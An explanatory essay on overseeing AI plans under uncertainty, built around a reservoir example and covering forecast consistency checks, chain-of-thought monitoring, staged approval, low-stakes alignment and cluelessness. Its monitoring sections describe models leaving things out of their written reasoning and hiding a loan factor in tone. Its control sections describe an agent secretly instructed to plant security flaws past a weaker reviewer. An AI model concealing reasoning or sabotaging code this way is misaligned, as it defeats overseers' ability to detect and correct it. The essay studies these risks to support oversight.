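An overseer can find some errors before the outcome is known. If a predictor gives a 5% chance that the town will run short and an 85% chance that it won't, the two add up to 90% instead of 100%, so at least one of them is wrong by five percentage points or more. The overseer doesn't know which one, but it knows on 1 March that the predictor has made a reducible error.

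*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) checks forecasts against three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. The probabilities of a set of outcomes must also add up to 100% if exactly one of them will happen, such as a dry, a normal or a wet summer. And an event can't be more likely than another event it implies, so the reservoir can't be more likely to fall below 20% than below 35%.

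For each question, an AI model wrote related questions, and a forecasting system answered all of them and recorded its reasoning. A smaller model, trained for the task, then read the answers and reasoning together and revised the probabilities. The revisions lowered the average Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 on questions from ForecastBench, the public test of AI forecasters, and reduced the various kinds of contradiction by 82 to 90%. Without the written reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

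Fixing contradictions doesn't always improve accuracy. Yuan and colleagues also asked an AI model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts. It removed every contradiction, but the reconciled forecasts had a Brier score 4% worse than the originals.

Consistency checks only compare forecasts with each other. A predictor that gives a 20% chance of a shortage and an 80% chance of enough water is consistent, even if the best available probability of a shortage is 5%. One that gives a valve a 98% chance of being sound and a 2% chance of being cracked is consistent whether or not the valve is cracked. The checks would also miss a dishonest predictor that skewed all its answers in the same direction. Passing them is therefore only weak evidence that the forecasts are right, although a contradiction does prove that something is wrong.

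### Read the planner's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. An overseer who reads it may find the careless addition, the unsupported assumption about the valve, or a remark that the village's wells will run dry. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in reading this text alongside other safety methods. It also warns that such reading misses some misbehavior, and that changes in how companies build AI could make the text less informative.

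Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this is happening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that people typically monitor an AI with a second AI, which reads the first one's actions and the reasoning in which it plans them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

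Models can now do more without writing anything down. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng, the hardest math problems that earlier models could solve without written working would take a strong student about six minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for the newest result. Recent models are also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI didn't measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

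OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning to better basic training, and its ability to control its written reasoning to later stages of training. It concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning, but notes that these two abilities are imperfect measures of this difficulty.

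The loan test shows that reasoning can mislead even without pressure to hide anything. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, but the model still hid the nationality in its tone. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. Penalties can make the problem worse, though. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid training a model on its monitor's verdicts, since the model could learn to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up.

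AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or that takes a lot of reasoning. Planning a whole reservoir probably takes a lot of reasoning, so the town has good reason to ask for the planner's working. The overseer would learn something important if the working mentioned the wells, but couldn't conclude from their absence that the planner never thought about them. Even a complete and honest record could give only the planner's odds of a dry summer.

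### Where each view would put the effort

If better prediction can close the gap, researchers should focus on building stronger trusted predictors and getting planners to reveal what they know. The town should buy more sensors and inspect more valves. After each shortage, someone should look for the clue everyone missed and teach the next predictor to find it.

If some of the deciding facts are unresolved, counting missed failures is a poor way to compare oversight methods. Training an overseer to avoid misses would push it toward rejecting every plan, even good ones. A better test is whether the overseer's risk estimates are accurate, and whether more information or a stronger predictor would have separated the risky plans from the safe ones.

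How much each kind of work can help depends on the cause of the error. In the simulated reservoirs, poor reasoning caused about a third of the overly cautious overseer's error, and missing soil readings caused about a fifth. Debate, training on real outcomes and consistency checks could reduce the error from poor reasoning, and sensors could remove the error from missing readings. Just under half the error would remain, because it came from rain that hadn't fallen yet. To reduce the harm from that part, the town would have to change the plan, for example by releasing less water.

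## Decide on a plan whose failure cannot be ruled out

By now the overseer may have checked everything it can. Someone has redone the inflow calculation, an inspector has found no fault with the valves, and the only remaining danger is a 5% chance of a dry summer, an estimate nobody can improve on 1 March. The overseer can approve the plan, reject it, reduce the harm a dry summer would do, wait, or approve the plan in stages.

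### What each choice is worth

In units of $100,000, full approval is worth 100 to the town in a normal summer, because the dam gets its repairs, and −3,000 in a dry one. Its expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 3,000, or −55. Rejection is worth 0, so if these were the only choices, the overseer should reject the plan even though it would probably succeed.

Under staged approval, crews lower the water only part of the way in spring and repair the upper part of the dam. On 1 June the overseer looks at the spring's rain and streamflow and decides whether the crews may continue. Working in two rounds costs more, so the completed plan is worth 90 instead of 100. Stopping in June still leaves the town with the upper repairs, worth 20, and enough water for a dry summer. The June signal gives a warning before 80% of dry summers and a false alarm before 10% of normal ones. If a dry summer comes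 without a warning, the town loses the full 3,000.

| Summer and June signal | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no warning | 0.855 | 90 | 76.95 |
| Normal, false alarm | 0.095 | 20 | 1.90 |
| Dry, warning | 0.040 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Dry, no warning | 0.010 | −3,000 | −30.00 |

The total is 49.65, so the overseer should accept the staged plan, even though it should reject the unstaged one. The staged plan is also better than the more cautious option of doing the upper repairs and always stopping in June, which is worth a certain 20.

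A perfect predictor would let the town approve the plan in full before normal summers and reject it before dry ones, which is worth 0.95 × 100, or 95. That is 45.35 more than staging, so no predictor is worth more than 45.35 to a town that can stage the plan. (A town that knew a dry summer was coming could still do the upper repairs and stop, which would raise both figures by 1.) A real predictor would be worth less because it would have to forecast rain that hasn't fallen yet.

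If everything else stays the same, full approval is best when the chance of a dry summer is below about 0.7%, staging is best from there to about 9.4%, and doing only the upper repairs is best above that. In the earlier example of a second town, ocean temperatures moved the risk of a shortage to 1%, 9% or 20%. With the values used here, 1% and 9% both lead to staging, so only the 20% forecast would change the decision.

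The town can also buy emergency tanks and contract for tanker trucks, which might cut the loss in a dry summer from 3,000 to 1,000. Under full approval this would be worth 100, raising the expected value from −55 to 45. Under staging it would be worth only 20, because only one summer in a hundred is dry without warning. The town should therefore decide on the schedule before it decides how much to spend on tanks and trucks.

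### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. A developer who waits a year can still build, but can't restore the wilderness after building. Preserving the land therefore has an extra value if people may learn more in the meantime, and a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves that value out. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, though many economists call it option value. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year.

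In the reservoir example, an overseer who had to settle the whole schedule in March, without the June signal, would do the upper repairs and stop, for a value of 20. Being able to look in June and then choose raises the value to 49.65, so that option is worth 29.65. Full approval gives up the option because released water can't be recovered.

The irreversibility effect holds when the choice is all or nothing, but it can fail when people also choose how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, though not when people care very strongly about keeping their consumption steady from year to year.

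Waiting also preserves the option. If the overseer does nothing until June and then approves the plan unless there is a warning, it gets the same signal, but the crews start late. If the late start reduces the plan's value in a normal summer to 80, waiting is worth 0.855 × 80 − 30, or 38.4. Waiting would beat staging only if the late plan were worth more than about 93 in a normal summer.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) makes a similar comparison for companies that can adopt an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait for better systems. In the model, a pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Greater uncertainty about future systems makes both waiting and piloting more attractive, even if the average forecast stays the same, because a company that hasn't committed can take the good outcomes and decline the bad ones. Tewari is a venture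 investor and the model has only two periods, but the effect of uncertainty follows from the mathematics of options and doesn't depend on the details of the AI market.

### When stages don't help

Staging depends on a warning that arrives before the plan becomes irreversible. If the June signal detected only 60% of dry summers, staging would be worth about the same as stopping after the upper repairs. At 47% it would be no better than rejecting the plan, and below 11% it would be worse than full approval, since the town would pay for two rounds of work and learn almost nothing. Some plans have no useful halfway point. For example, once a company publishes an AI model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

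Stopping can also do harm, since a half-repaired dam might be weaker than an untouched one. If stopping in June left the town 348 worse off instead of 20 better off, staging the work would have no benefit. If it left the town more than about 826 worse off, the town would do better to finish the work even after a warning, so the June review would have no purpose.

A stop rule only helps if people obey it. In the example, 70% of warnings are false alarms. After a few of them, with crews on site and money spent, a council may be tempted to carry on, even though continuing after a warning has an expected value of −826. Tewari cites the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who warn that a sequence of decisions isn't automatically an option. Someone must have a credible right to stop, the possible loss up to that point must be limited, and a real decision must remain.

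The overseer may also be unable to say in advance what should stop the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers build AI agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take or all the ways it might fail. The paper concludes that people have to judge an agent's actions while it works. But it also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, and cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how much worse approvals become as their number grows.

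Dividing a plan into fifty stages may therefore give less protection than dividing it into two. It makes sense to schedule reviews for when important facts become known, as in June, and to base the stop rule on results rather than causes. "Stop if the reservoir is below 60% on 1 June" covers a dry spring, a leaking valve and heavy water use by farmers without naming any of them. The rule would not cover a poisonous sealant, which leaves the water level unchanged.

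### When no single decision matters much

An overseer that reviews many small plans can learn from failures instead of trying to foresee each one. Christiano describes such cases in *Low stakes alignment*, where he defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. Only the AI's average behavior matters over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

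His formal version uses three quantities. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can gain or lose, $T$ the number of decisions, and $k$ the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is for the AI's total shortfall, compared with an AI that does what people intend, to grow no faster than

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

Because the total shortfall grows with the square root of $T$, the average per decision shrinks as $T$ grows. If $\rho$ and $k$ are both 1 and the shortfall equals the bound, the total over 10,000 decisions is 100, or 0.01 per decision. Mathematicians have proved bounds like this for simple learning problems. Christiano gives reasons to expect something similar for neural networks, but no proof.

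Small daily adjustments to the dam's gates could meet this definition, but the March release doesn't, because one decision can lose 3,000. The delay $k$ also matters. If one AI system plans 1,000 reservoirs and nobody sees any results until August, it can repeat the same small mistake 1,000 times before anyone corrects it. Christiano adds that a low-stakes situation can still be unsafe. Thousands of small changes that people don't understand could make things worse, and retraining wouldn't help unless someone could recognize those changes as bad.

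### A guaranteed rate of bad outcomes

Calibrated Collective Oversight, the method from Overman and Bayati that grows more cautious after each bad outcome, also suits long runs of decisions. Let $U(a)$ be the stronger agent's own score for an action $a$, $q_i(a)$ the score from overseer $i$, and $a_0$ the cautious default. The system picks the action with the highest value of

$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|.$$

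The overseers don't have to agree on what is good, because the penalty counts differences from the default in either direction. After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight of the penalty:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of bad outcomes that the user will accept and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Above some weight $\bar\lambda$, the penalty outweighs any advantage and the system always picks the default. Overman and Bayati assume that the default never causes a loss, so $\lambda$ then falls again and can never get more than one step above $\bar\lambda$. Adding up all the updates gives the guarantee. After decisions 0 to $t$, the average loss is at most

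$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}.$$

The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the situations. It requires that there is a harmless default action, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, and that someone observes the losses. Random errors or a limited delay in those observations weaken the bound but don't invalidate it.

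Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. An AI agent wrote three fixes for each problem, using a different amount of effort for each fix, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker AI model reviewed the fixes ten times, each time seeing only four randomly chosen files from the rest of the program. With no oversight, the system deployed a sabotaged fix for 55% of the problems and solved 29%. Always choosing the quickest fix, which was never sabotaged, solved 12%. With a target of 5%, the system deployed sabotaged fixes for 5.0% of the problems and solved 14.3%.

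The method hit its target but gave up most of the benefit of the more thorough work. It did better in a text-based adventure game where players can lie, steal or do harm. With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent scored about as well as it did without oversight.

In the software test, the system also learned right after each decision whether it had deployed a flaw, because the researchers had planted the flaws themselves. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in practice such information is often sparse or comes from another fallible judge. The harmless default is also doubtful for the reservoir, because leaving the water where it is leaves the dam unrepaired.

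On the first decision, $t$ is 0, and the bound is at least $\alpha + 1$ unless the system starts with $\lambda_0$ above $\bar\lambda$. No loss can exceed 1, so a bound this high rules out no possible loss. If the system starts above $\bar\lambda$, it picks the default. It can therefore guarantee a safe first decision only by rejecting the plan.

### A low average and a single catastrophe

A 5% rate over 300 software problems means 15 deployed security flaws, which a company might find and repair. If any one of them could destroy the company, the average would not be reassuring. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

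*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision. If every decision carries a 1% risk, the chance of getting through 100 of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Most learning theory instead aims to shrink the average loss per decision toward zero, which permits any number of costly mistakes as long as they become rarer. The paper's goal is for the total risk, not just the average, to approach that of a trusted mentor whom the AI can ask for help.

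In the worst case, an AI that can ask a mentor for help provably must either keep asking constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one every time. If the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, the AI can ask less and less often while the extra risk it adds to the mentor's approaches zero. But designers have to know how long the AI will run so they can choose the algorithm's settings to fit the whole run. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a follow-up paper, explains that the total added risk falls as the planned number of decisions grows, not as time passes.

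This guarantee compares the AI with its mentor. If a careful engineer would accept a 5% chance of a dry summer, an AI that learned perfectly from the engineer would accept it too. The method helps with what the AI could learn from someone else, but not with an unresolved fact.

The town's risk also builds up over the years. Staging leaves a 1% chance each year of a dry summer without a warning. If the town repeated such a plan every year for 30 years, it would have about a 26% chance of at least one, compared with about 79% for a dry summer under full approval. A town that can recover from a shortage may reasonably accept the 26% risk. If a shortage would empty the town for good, the council should instead limit the total risk over the whole period. To keep that total below 1% over 30 years, it could accept only about 0.03% a year.

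### When no probability is defensible

These calculations need a number for the risk, which so far has been the best available probability, $p^*$. Rainfall records make 5% a reasonable estimate of the chance of a dry summer. But a plan also has consequences for which nobody has records, and some philosophers argue that people are clueless about most of what their actions cause.

The philosopher James Lenman made this argument in 2000 against consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Many acts change which people are later born, and those people's lives affect all later history. As a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare presents the argument, starting the Holocaust changed who was later born, so if consequentialism were true, people could hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. Since they plainly can tell, consequentialism is false on this argument.

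Greaves (2016) agrees in *Cluelessness* that the unforeseen effects are large. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change when they conceive a child and therefore which child they have. Such effects do not cancel out, because if each is as likely to be good as bad, their sum tends to move further from zero as they accumulate.

But a decision depends on expected value, and Greaves finds no difficulty in comparing expected values in cases like this. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel out, so they don't change the difference in expected value between the acts. Similarly, both lowering the reservoir and leaving it full will affect who drives past the dam and who meets whom.

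Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on giving possibilities equal probabilities when one has no reason to think any of them more likely than the others. That rule can contradict itself. Someone who knows nothing about a book's cover could give red a chance of one half (red or not red) or one in ten (red or one of nine other colors). Greaves replies that such contradictions rule out only the unrestricted version. People rightly use some version of the rule for an unfamiliar coin, and doctors rely on similar assumptions when they interpret medical trials.

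Greaves sees a more serious problem when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the future size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this does good and that it does harm. These arguments don't mirror each other, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong. A repaired dam could raise a similar question, since a secure water supply might make the region richer or might attract more people to a place where the river is drying up. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between harmless and serious cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks.

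The overseer can use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the evidence supports any probability from 1% to 20% for the reservoir's loss of 3,000. Staging is better than full approval throughout this range, and doing only the upper repairs is always better than rejection, so the overseer can rule out full approval and rejection. The range doesn't settle the choice between staging and the upper repairs, because staging is worth 76 at 1% and −50 at 20%, while the upper repairs are worth 20 either way.

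Greaves compares three rules for such a case. A liberal rule permits any option that no single alternative beats across the whole range, so the overseer may pick either of the two. A restrictive rule forbids any option that some alternative beats anywhere in the range, so here it forbids both. The rule she finds most promising leaves it indeterminate which option is permitted. That may explain why such choices feel uncomfortable, but it doesn't help the overseer choose.

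An overseer can't avoid the problem by rejecting every plan whose distant effects it can't assess, because rejection has distant effects too. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman, holds that a speculative harm counts against an act only if the harm is more likely with the act than without it. An overseer who fears that repairing the dam will lead to some unknown disaster therefore needs a reason to think that such a disaster is less likely if the dam isn't repaired. Someone who refused to act whenever they couldn't weigh the conflicting reasons could do very little, since Greaves notes that going to war, raising taxes, choosing a job and having children all involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh.

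Rejection can still have an advantage because it preserves the option to decide later, not because the overseer knows the future any better. An overseer that rejects the plan this March can usually approve it next March, with another year of evidence, whereas nobody can put the released water back. But if the dam may not survive another flood season without repairs, waiting a year is irreversible too.
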